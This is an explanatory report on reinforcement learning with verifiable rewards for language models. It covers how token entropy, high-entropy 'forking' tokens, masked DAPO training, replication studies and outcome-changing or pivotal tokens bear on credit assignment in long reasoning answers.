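# High-entropy forking tokens and the real decision points in language-model reinforcement learning

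## How reinforcement learning treats generated text

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text that the next step depends on. Developers first train a model to imitate existing text. Many then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, attributes the long written reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to this kind of training.

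The usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one for correctness, and training then makes the answers that passed more probable and those that failed less probable. For a mathematics problem, the program checks only the final result. An answer to a hard competition problem can exceed ten thousand tokens, and the reward doesn't show which of them mattered. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to identify the tokens that matter. Their results bear on how RLVR can succeed with so little feedback, and on whether a long text contains nearly as many decisions as tokens.

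### Text as a sequence of decisions

A model asked "What is 15 × 12?" might write "15 × 10 = 150, and 15 × 2 = 30, so the answer is 180." To apply reinforcement learning, we have to describe this as a series of states, actions and rewards, called a Markov decision process. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard description. The state is the question plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, because the new state is always the old one with the new token added to the end. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits its end-of-text token. The answer is then checked and given a reward of, say, 1 for "180" and 0 for anything else.

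In this description, the model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete continuation sampled from the model. The value of a state is the probability of success from that point, which can be estimated by sampling many rollouts from the same unfinished text and calculating the fraction that end in 180.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the success probability is 0.86 once the model has written "15 × 10 = 150, and 15 × 2 =". Treat each number as a single token. The model writes "30" next with probability 0.9 and "35" with probability 0.1. The success probability is 0.95 after "30" but 0.05 after "35", since the model only occasionally corrects the mistake. A token's advantage is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, so "30" has an advantage of +0.09 and "35" has one of −0.81.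 The correct token's advantage is small because the model was probably going to write it anyway. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages cancel exactly (0.9 × 0.09 = 0.1 × 0.81), and the weighted advantages of all possible next tokens sum to zero at every position in every text.

Each step starts where the previous one stopped, so the advantages along a whole rollout add up to the final reward minus the starting success probability. For the correct answer, they are 0.11 for the opening, 0.09 for "30" and 0.05 for the remainder, which total 0.25. For the answer containing "35", the total is 0.11 − 0.81 − 0.05 = −0.75. *OPPO* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate such quantities, calls this total a credit budget. Dividing it among the tokens is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to a reward that comes at the end. In the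 failed answer, the token "35" is responsible for almost all of the loss, but the trainer receives only the final reward of 0. Measuring the success probabilities in between would take many extra rollouts from each of many unfinished texts.

### Measuring uncertainty at one position

The model's uncertainty about its next token is much cheaper to obtain. The usual measure is entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define the token entropy at position $t$ as

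$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j},$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of the $j$-th token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model is certain, the entropy is zero. If it gives one token 0.99 and another 0.01, the sum is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats. An even split between two tokens gives log 2, about 0.69, and an even split among four gives log 4, about 1.39. Raising *e* to the entropy turns it back into something like a count of live options, which comes to 1.06, 2 and 4 in these three cases. The 0.9/0.1 position in the multiplication has an entropy of about 0.33 nats, or 1.4 options.

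Wang and colleagues point out that entropy depends on the whole distribution at a position, so the same word can have high entropy in one sentence and almost none in another. The formula does not include reward, so a single pass of the model over a finished answer gives the entropy at every position, without rollouts or knowledge of whether the answer was right. This makes entropy an attractive proxy for importance, but it is also the reason to check whether entropy measures importance.

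### From one reward to thousands of updates

Nearly all RLVR methods use some version of the policy gradient, a rule for changing the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward $J$ goes up:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token $a_t$ it wrote in state $s_t$, and $A_t$ is that token's advantage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reads the formula as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely and a score for how good the token was. The update raises the token's probability if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

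The advantage $A_t$ is hard to estimate. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the value of every unfinished text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a predictor that is accurate at every earlier token. Its replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses that number as the advantage of every token in the answer.

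If the model answers "What is 15 × 12?" eight times and gets it right six times, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a correct answer then receives +0.58, and every token in a wrong one receives −1.73. In a wrong answer that starts with the correct step "15 × 10 = 150" and later mistakenly writes "35", the tokens in the correct step receive the same −1.73 as the error.

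This is a mistake within a single answer, but the errors average out over many answers. A token that makes no difference to the result appears in right and wrong answers in the proportions expected by chance, so the pushes up and down cancel. The pushes on "35" do not cancel, because it appears mostly in wrong answers. Han and Hu give the general result that replacing each token's own advantage with the whole answer's reward, minus a suitable baseline, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a separate matter. Lambert notes that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.) The shortcut does add noise, so it takes many samples to distinguish the useful part of the signal from the accidental part.

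Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with a refinement of GRPO introduced in *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. *DAPO* makes four changes to GRPO, and the most relevant here is "clip-higher". Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a fixed proportion, usually 20 per cent per round of sampling, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clip-higher raises this limit to 28 per cent so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. The team found that without clip-higher, the model's entropy fell quickly during training, until some groups of sampled answers were nearly identical.

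DAPO's remaining changes affect which answers count and by how much. It discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the answers to such a question have zero advantage. It weights all tokens equally, whereas GRPO weights all answers equally and so gives each token in a long answer less weight. It also adds a penalty that increases as answers approach the length limit. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 30 per cent with plain GRPO and 50 per cent with all of DAPO's changes.

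### Why the training should be harder than it is

The length limit in that experiment was 20,480 tokens. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained wrote between about 9,000 and 12,000 tokens per answer on the same kind of problem, and Zhang puts DeepSeek-R1's average at about 23,000. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task's horizon as the token budget. By that definition, a 10,000-token answer with one reward at the end is a credit-assignment problem of 10,000 steps. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) objects that thousands of token-level actions come before any reward and that the position of the first error varies widely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which Zhang calls "a crude approximation that nonetheless works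 for shorter trajectories". The DAPO result shows that it also works for long answers.

Part of the puzzle may come from how actions are counted. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on training with human preferences, observes that when transitions are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, each token need not be treated as an action. The whole answer can be one action, which makes the horizon one step instead of 10,000. This is mathematically valid, but it doesn't remove the noise, because the action is drawn from an enormous set and the gradient is still a sum over the same tokens.

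The success of the training also has a limit, which does not appear to depend on token count. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse problems with $n$ sub-problems, each of which the model solves with probability $p$ once it has solved the ones before it. With only a final reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. For $p = 0.9$, that factor is 0.59 with ten sub-problems and about 0.005 with a hundred. Since $p^n$ is the chance of solving every sub-problem, the signal in this model depends on how often the policy succeeds, not on how many tokens it spends on each sub-problem. Consistent with this, training on the final reward alone made no progress in their experiments on mathematics problems that the model almost never solved. The fact to be explained is therefore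 that training with one reward per answer works on very long answers provided that a fair share of them are already correct.

One proposed explanation is that few of the 10,000 tokens are real choices. Wang and colleagues note that in the control tasks of traditional reinforcement learning, the programmer typically fixes the spread of the action distribution in advance, so every step is equally uncertain. In generated text, grammar, spelling and the rules of algebra almost completely determine most tokens, leaving only a minority open. Wang and colleagues also report that training can work when only the most uncertain fifth of tokens contribute to the update. If the other tokens carry out choices already made, the decision horizon, meaning the number of real choices between the question and the reward, could be far shorter than the text. A stretch of tokens would then behave like one larger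 action, which is called temporal abstraction.

### Two meanings of "forking token"

This explanation needs a way to tell which tokens are the real choices, and here the literature uses one name for two things.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) define a forking token as one that would greatly change the outcome if it were replaced with another. For example, a model asked to name the current British head of state names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes "The current year is 2021", and King Charles if it writes "2024" instead. To find such tokens, they had a model write one answer, then went back to each position, substituted every reasonably probable alternative, and sampled a batch of continuations from each. A fork is a place where the distribution of final answers shifts sharply. In GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, they found forks at content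 words, as one would expect, and also at punctuation marks. The definition ignores correctness, so a token that moves the model from one wrong answer to another also qualifies.

Wang and colleagues also use the term "forking tokens" for tokens with high entropy. Their reason is that the tokens with the highest average entropy include "wait", "however" and "suppose", which seem to mark places where an argument could change direction. But they select tokens by entropy alone and do not measure how each one affects the final answer.

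The two definitions can conflict even in the multiplication problem. The entropy is 0.33 nats where the model writes "30" or "35", and that choice moves the success probability from 0.95 to 0.05. If the model later gives "so" and "thus" equal probability, the entropy is 0.69 nats, twice as high, but the answer will be 180 either way.

In this report, a "high-entropy token" is a token at one of the positions where the model was most uncertain, usually the top 20 per cent. An "outcome-changing token" is one that shifts the success probability or the distribution of final answers, regardless of how sure the model was of it.

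## High-entropy tokens and training on them alone

Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, first had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. They calculated the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token prediction at each of more than a million positions. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 per cent of the positions and at least 0.672 nats at the most uncertain fifth.

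With only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.01 nats means the model gives one of them a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and an entropy of 0.672 nats means a split of roughly 60 to 40. Nearly a third of positions lie between these values, where the model clearly favours one token but could still write another. In the multiplication example, the choice between "30" and "35" has an entropy of 0.33 nats, which puts it in this middle band, below the top fifth. The even choice between "so" and "thus", at 0.69 nats, is just inside the top fifth.

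The team then averaged the entropy of each token over all its appearances, ignoring rare tokens. The hundred tokens with the highest average entropy include connectives such as "unless", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce something into a derivation, such as "assume" and "define". The hundred with the lowest are mostly word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens connect one stretch of reasoning to the next, while low-entropy tokens finish what is already under way. They add that most tokens in between do some of both.

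Other researchers found that high-entropy tokens are a less uniform group. In the word clouds in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the low-entropy tokens include function words like "the" and "of", but the high-entropy tokens also include function words, mixed with words that carry meaning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the candidates are "company" and "company's", which has high entropy even though the two options mean much the same.

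### Two temperatures

A word list can't show whether the choice of word matters, so Wang and colleagues changed how the words were chosen. A sampling program divides a model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 exaggerates the differences between them. The team used one temperature wherever the entropy exceeded 0.672 and another everywhere else, then varied each in turn while holding the other at 1.

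Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the uncertain positions gave far better results than raising it at the others, where the change could reduce the output to nonsense. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Wang and colleagues say the test confirms the uncertain tokens' "role as decision points".

The nonsense has a simpler explanation, which is that raising the temperature makes wrong tokens more likely even where the model is confident. If the odds against the wrong token are 999 to 1, a temperature of 2 shrinks them to about 32 to 1. The wrong token then appears about 3 per cent of the time, and over a hundred such positions the model will almost certainly write at least one. This would happen whether or not the uncertain tokens were forks. The harm from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions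 is better evidence, since it suggests that some variety there helps the model. But the intervention changes every uncertain position at once, so it doesn't show how many of them affected the answer.

### The same positions stay uncertain

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training changes which tokens have high entropy. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and collected answers from the final model. They then measured the entropy at each position in these answers using earlier versions of the model, and compared which positions fell in each version's top fifth. The overlap between the final model and the untrained one was 86.67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Overlap with the untrained model stayed above 98 per cent until step 112, was about 93 per cent from step 160 to step 800, and had fallen to 87 per cent by step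 864.

Positions with higher entropy in the base model tended to gain more entropy during reinforcement learning, while entropy at nearly certain positions hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning acts at positions where the pretraining text allowed several plausible next tokens.

The 87 per cent overlap measures where the model is unsure, not what it prefers there. If training turned a 60/40 preference into a 40/60 one, the position's entropy would stay the same, and so would its place in the ranking.

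### The masked objective

The main experiment trains on the top fifth alone. The team took DAPO's objective and added one factor, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$, which equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o^i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o^i|}\mathbb{1}\big[H^i_t\ge\tau_\rho\big]\,\min\Big(r^i_t\hat A^i,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r^i_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\hat A^i\Big)\right]$$

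The sums run over the $G$ answers to one question, $o^1$ to $o^G$, and over the tokens in each. As in ordinary DAPO, $\hat A^i$ is the advantage that all tokens in an answer share, and $r^i_t$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. DAPO's clipping limits for this ratio are 0.8 and 1.28.

The trainer computes the entropy $H^i_t$ at every position, ranks all the positions in the batch together, and sets the threshold $\tau_\rho$ so that a fraction $\rho$ lies above it. In the main runs, $\rho$ is 20 per cent. The mask sets the contribution of every token below the threshold to zero. Because the ranking covers the whole batch, an answer may keep far fewer than a fifth of its tokens if the model was confident when writing it, or many more if the model was uncertain.

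The mask does not make credit assignment any more precise. In the earlier example, a wrong answer to "What is 15 × 12?" gave each of its tokens an advantage of −1.73. With a threshold of 0.672, the mask would remove the update on "35", the token that made the answer wrong, and keep the −1.73 on the harmless choice between "so" and "thus". The model may still learn something about "35", because all positions share parameters and an update at one position changes predictions at others.

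### Results with a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with ordinary and masked DAPO, using the same settings for both, about 17,000 mathematics problems and a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer. They tested each trained model on six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at every problem. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Model | Accuracy, all tokens (%) | Accuracy, top fifth (%) | Gain (points) | Length, all tokens | Length, top fifth |
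|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.10 | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +2.99 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.53 | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The gains in the abstract are larger. On AIME 2025 the 32B model rose from 45.63 to 56.67 per cent, a gain of 11.04 points, and on AIME 2024 from 55.83 to 63.54. The 14B model gained about 5 points on each. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 11 points is a little over three problems. The average counts every test equally, and these 60 AIME problems account for three quarters of the 32B model's average gain. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the model already scored 94 per cent and gained half a point. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of a three-point difference would remain if the training were repeated. Still,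 the pattern across model sizes is regular, and the more modest finding, that training on a fifth of the tokens did no visible harm, doesn't depend on the exact size of the gains.

The exact fraction seems to matter little. On the 8B model, keeping the 10, 20 or 50 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy gave similar scores. On the two larger models, keeping 10 per cent did slightly worse than keeping 20, and keeping all tokens did clearly worse. The reverse experiment, reported only for the 8B model, kept the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy and led to a substantial drop in scores.

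Two further results with the 32B model favour the mask. Although the model was trained almost entirely on mathematics, the versions that trained on only the top 10 or 20 per cent of tokens also beat the all-token version on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The curves were noisy, so the team smoothed them before plotting. They tentatively suggest that reinforcement learning preserves the model's uncertainty at high-entropy positions, whereas imitating fixed texts makes a model more certain and so more likely to memorise. When they raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training, the AIME 2024 score rose to 68.12. They don't report a score for the all-token version under the same conditions.

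Evidence outside the Qwen family is thin. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B solved about 1 per cent of the training problems and soon began repeating words, so the team first trained it to imitate 10,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-32B. Masked training then beat ordinary training and produced longer answers, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. The experiment is also only partly a test of another family, because the Llama model had just learned to write like Qwen.

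### Attempts to repeat the result

Several later groups used the mask as a baseline for their own methods. They have some incentive to beat it, but little incentive to misreport how it compares with ordinary training.

*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication. It moved the released masking code into its own training program and used the same training problems, but with older Qwen2.5 models, GRPO instead of DAPO, and a limit of 4,096 tokens. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy* also used GRPO, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) ran a quick diagnostic using DAPO on Qwen3-8B, the smallest of Wang and colleagues' three models, with 40 per cent of its training data and reduced test sets. The scores are averages over each study's own tests, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

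| Study | Model | All tokens | High-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.86 | 42.98 |
| *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.66 | 38.80 |
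| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | Qwen3-8B | 34.39 | 34.35 |

In five of the six rows, masking and ordinary GRPO differ by less than one point, with neither consistently ahead. Masking leads by eight points on the DeepSeek model, but there ordinary GRPO had lowered the score below the untrained model's 37.75. Masking did improve on the untrained model by five points, which suggests that it can protect a run that would otherwise deteriorate.

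The averages also obscure lower scores on AIME. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the masked run matched ordinary training overall but scored only 1.84 on AIME, against 5.83 for ordinary training. Lv and colleagues saw AIME scores fall slightly at all three sizes. AIME has the hardest problems in either study, and Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains on it.

None of this contradicts the original results, because all of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain at 8 billion. These studies did not test their 14B and 32B results, which involved answers of up to 20,000 tokens. The replications support the weaker claim that discarding four fifths of the token updates usually does little harm to performance.

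Results from other kinds of task are similar. Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, applied the mask to Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and rewarded it for code that compiled, had the right inputs and outputs, and behaved like a reference design. They also measured uncertainty across about 210,000 tokens. They found high uncertainty at words such as "always", "if" and "assign", which control what a circuit does and when, and almost no uncertainty at closing words such as "endmodule".

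More than 80 per cent of the Verilog tokens had an entropy below 0.15 nats. The top fifth therefore includes positions where the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 96 per cent. Those positions would have fallen well below the threshold in the mathematics census. Because the cutoff is relative, it selects a fifth of the tokens however many real choices a text contains.

Shi and Gao's main result is a 14.7-point improvement over the best earlier reinforcement-learning system on a test called RTLLM. That comparison also reflects their data, fine-tuning and reward, so their ablation isolates the mask better. On 143 machine-written problems, the chance of a correct first attempt was 72.7 per cent with no mask and 72.9 per cent when they kept only the top fifth of tokens. At an intermediate setting, keeping the top 40 per cent, it fell to 67.8 per cent, which nothing in the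 theory predicts. The drop looks like noise of several points, much larger than the mask's 0.2-point effect. On RTLLM itself, the mask raised functional correctness from 62.0 to 68.9 per cent, but the test has 29 problems, so the gain is only two problems. The best score there, 72.4 per cent, came from discarding only the lowest fifth of tokens.

*SMOPD* (2026) applied the mask outside reinforcement learning, to a form of self-distillation in which a model trains on its own predictions over several turns of conversation. Masking added 2.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.5 at 4 billion and 1.0 at 8 billion, in short runs with a single random seed each. If this trend is real, the benefit shrinks as the model grows, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues saw.

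### Why the gain need not come from decisions

Wang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning works mainly by improving the tokens that set the direction of the reasoning. This follows only if their result depends on the mask having kept these tokens in particular, and if the reason is that these tokens are decision points.

The study has no run that keeps a random fifth of the tokens, and the appendix contains only pictures of token entropy. This omission matters because the gradient is a sum over tokens. If each token were kept at random with probability 0.2, the expected gradient would point in the same direction as the full one, only smaller and noisier. Training might then work quite well with a fifth of the tokens even if no token were special. The finding that 20 per cent is enough is thus weak evidence for forks. The poor result from the lowest-entropy 80 per cent is stronger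 evidence, since it shows that the selection matters, at least for the 8B model.

The choice of training tokens could matter for reasons other than whether they mark decision points, however. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to exploration. A model that keeps producing varied answers has more chances to find good ones, which training can then reinforce. In their runs, training on the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy kept the model's overall entropy higher than training on the top 10, 50 or 100 per cent did, from early in training until scores levelled off. Training on the lowest 80 per cent sharply reduced entropy. That run may have failed because its tokens held little useful signal or because the model stopped exploring, and the experiment can't separate the two.

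*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy* uses an approximation that shows how ordinary training uses up entropy. From one step to the next,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the covariance runs over the possible next tokens. When training rewards tokens that the model already favours, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This happens often, because favoured tokens make up most of any correct answer. In that study's runs with the 1.5B model, entropy dropped steeply under ordinary GRPO and gradually under the mask. On this account the mask acts as a brake on overconfidence.

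Training can restrain changes on low-entropy tokens without leaving those tokens out. The same study kept them in the update but penalised the model for drifting from its starting point on them. With 16 attempts per problem, this averaged 43.3 on the 1.5B model, against 42.6 for masking them out and 35.4 for plain GRPO. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, which scored 66.0 with the low-entropy tokens masked out and 67.1 with them kept in under tighter constraints. If restraining these tokens works at least as well as removing them, the benefit probably comes more from preserving variety in the model's outputs than from concentrating training on forking tokens.

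Entropy is not all that matters. The obvious way to increase it is to reward it directly with a bonus, but Wang and colleagues argue against this because it also raises entropy at positions where the model should be certain. In the GRPO experiments, such a bonus did worse than the mask on the 1.5B model (40.8 against 43.0) and made its entropy explode, but did slightly better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.6 against 38.8).

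Longer answers may also explain the gain, since masking lengthened them at all three of Wang and colleagues' model sizes, and more text gives a model more room to check its work. Lv and colleagues saw neither a consistent gain nor longer answers. Their models wrote about 1,100 tokens per answer with or without the mask. But length can't be the full explanation either. In Wang and colleagues' results, the 8B model's answers grew by 37 per cent and its accuracy rose by half a point, while the 32B model's answers grew by 24 per cent and its accuracy rose by four points.

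An experiment in *ReQAT* (2026), which involved no training, bears on whether answers succeed or fail at the uncertain positions. Two versions of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote a text together, one at full precision and one compressed to 4-bit numbers, which makes it more error-prone. Accuracy was higher when the compressed version chose only the high-entropy tokens than when it chose only the low-entropy ones, so it did less damage at the supposed decision points than in the routine text between them. This may be partly because low-entropy tokens are more numerous, which gave the compressed version more chances to make mistakes. Even so, the result shows that positions where a good model is nearly certain still matter for accuracy.

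*PEAR* (2025) deleted the most uncertain tokens from Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Keeping the 80 or even 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy maintained or improved accuracy, which fell sharply only at 40 per cent or less. *PEAR* concludes that the deleted tokens mostly drive excessive exploration. This is weaker evidence against forks than it seems, because deleting "suppose" from a finished argument still leaves the lines that carry out the supposition.

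After masked training, the 32B model's answers to AIME 2024 averaged about 12,200 tokens. If each token in the high-entropy fifth were a decision, the decision horizon would still be roughly 2,400 steps long.

The high-entropy tokens can't all be substantial decisions about the answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the uncertainty about which number the model will give is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Each token may reveal something about that number, but on average the amounts revealed over the whole text must add up to the initial uncertainty. If the census threshold also applies to the 32B model, its 2,400 most uncertain positions have a total entropy of at least 1,600 nats. More than 99 per cent of that entropy must then concern something other than the final number, such as wording, the order of steps, or different routes to the same result.

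The 6.9 nats could come from about ten even choices that each halve the range of possible answers, or from thousands of tokens that each shift the odds very slightly. The entropy is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires rollouts from before and after individual tokens.

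## Tokens that change the chance of a correct answer

To estimate a token's advantage, a researcher samples rollouts from just before and just after the token and compares the fractions that reach the correct answer. With 64 rollouts from each point, an estimated success probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference between the two estimates has one of about 0.09, so a real shift of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from chance. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each rollout must generate the rest of the answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, calculate that testing every position of a $T$-token answer with $N$ rollouts takes about $NT^2/2$ tokens. With 64 rollouts, that is 32 million tokens for a 1,000-token answer and 3.2 billion for a 10,000-token one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models writing fairly short answers.

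This before-and-after comparison shows little effect for a token that the model was likely to write anyway. The alternative is to force a different token at the same position and compare the success probabilities of the two branches. The difference is the value gap between the two tokens. In the earlier multiplication example, writing "30" raises the success probability by only 0.09, but the value gap between "30" and "35" is 0.90.

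### Forks in the distribution of answers

Bigelow and colleagues searched for forking tokens in answers to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. GPT-3.5 generated the base answers, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, the team tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Analysing each base answer took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

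Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when token $w$ stands at position $t$. Averaging over the tokens that the model might write there gives the outcome distribution at that position:

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}.$$

Where $o_t$ stays flat, the text is settling nothing about the final answer. A fork appears as a sudden jump.

One of their questions depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led the outcome distribution until position 34, where the model instead named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The distribution then concentrated on Sara. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the continuations led to completely different answers. The model's confidence in its answer rose from about 40 per cent at the start of the text to almost 100 per cent by the end.

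Other forks look less like turning points in an argument. In a physics question, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote the "9" of its final answer, "9.8 m/s²". The model had given "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" a probability of 29 per cent. In a word problem about electricity use, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" determined whether the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504. Both were wrong, as the correct answer was 21.

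To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured the distance of each $o_t$ from the distribution at the start of the answer. They fitted a series of straight lines to these distances and tested whether the data favoured at least one abrupt break over none by more than nine to one.

| Task | Answers with a change point (%) | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking whether a coin is heads up) | 0 | 0.20 |
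| StoryCloze (writing a story towards one of two endings) | 7 | 0.27 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 27 | 0.18 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30 | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32 | 0.26 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43 | 0.13 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63 | 0.30 |

In most of the answers without a change point, the model was confident of one outcome from beginning to end. A low count of change points therefore doesn't show that that kind of text contains few choices, because the question may have been easy for the model.

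The last column comes from a survival analysis, which estimates how likely the base answer is to get through sampling without a major change of outcome. At each position, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of the alternatives that would move the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. For a question with two possible answers, this means a shift of at least 42 percentage points. The chance of avoiding every hazard is

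$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

Bigelow and colleagues print the survival formula as one minus the product of the hazards, but that quantity would stay close to 1 in a long text, whereas their curves fall as the standard formula predicts. Small hazards compound quickly. If 30 positions each have one dangerous alternative with a probability of 5 per cent, survival is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21.

This explains how the coin-flip answers can have no change points yet a survival of only 0.20. The change-point test follows the base answer, where the model never took the dangerous alternatives, and an unlikely alternative hardly moves a weighted average. But the survival figures are probably too low. The formula assumes that a harmless substitution leaves the later hazards unchanged. The team also weighted each continuation by its probability, even though probable continuations already appear more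 often in the sample. A few of the 30 continuations can then dominate the result, and a chance difference between two small samples can be mistaken for a fork. The change-point counts are more reliable evidence because they allow for noise.

### Searching for pivotal tokens

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pivotal token search, a method that needs less computation. Microsoft used it to train phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. The report calls a token pivotal if it raises or lowers the success probability by more than a chosen amount. The method measures the success probability at both ends of a stretch of text and searches within that stretch only if the two values differ enough.

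Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has eight tokens and the threshold is 0.2.

| Tokens written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The search first compares the success probabilities at the two ends of the answer, 0.50 and 0.86. The gap exceeds 0.2, so the search splits the answer in half. The probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first half, so the search drops that half. It rises from 0.51 to 0.86 in the second half, so the search splits that half again. Tokens 7 and 8 change almost nothing. Tokens 5 and 6 together raise the probability from 0.51 to 0.85, and a last split shows that nearly all of this increase comes from token 6. The search needed five success probabilities instead of nine. Finding a single pivotal token among 1,024 would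 take 12 instead of 1,025.

This shortcut can miss pivotal tokens. If token 2 had raised the probability to 0.80 and token 3 had brought it back to 0.50, the first half would still have run from 0.50 to 0.51, so the search would have dropped it and missed both pivotal tokens. Abdin and colleagues guarantee only that the search finds every pivotal token when the success probability moves almost entirely in one direction over the whole answer.

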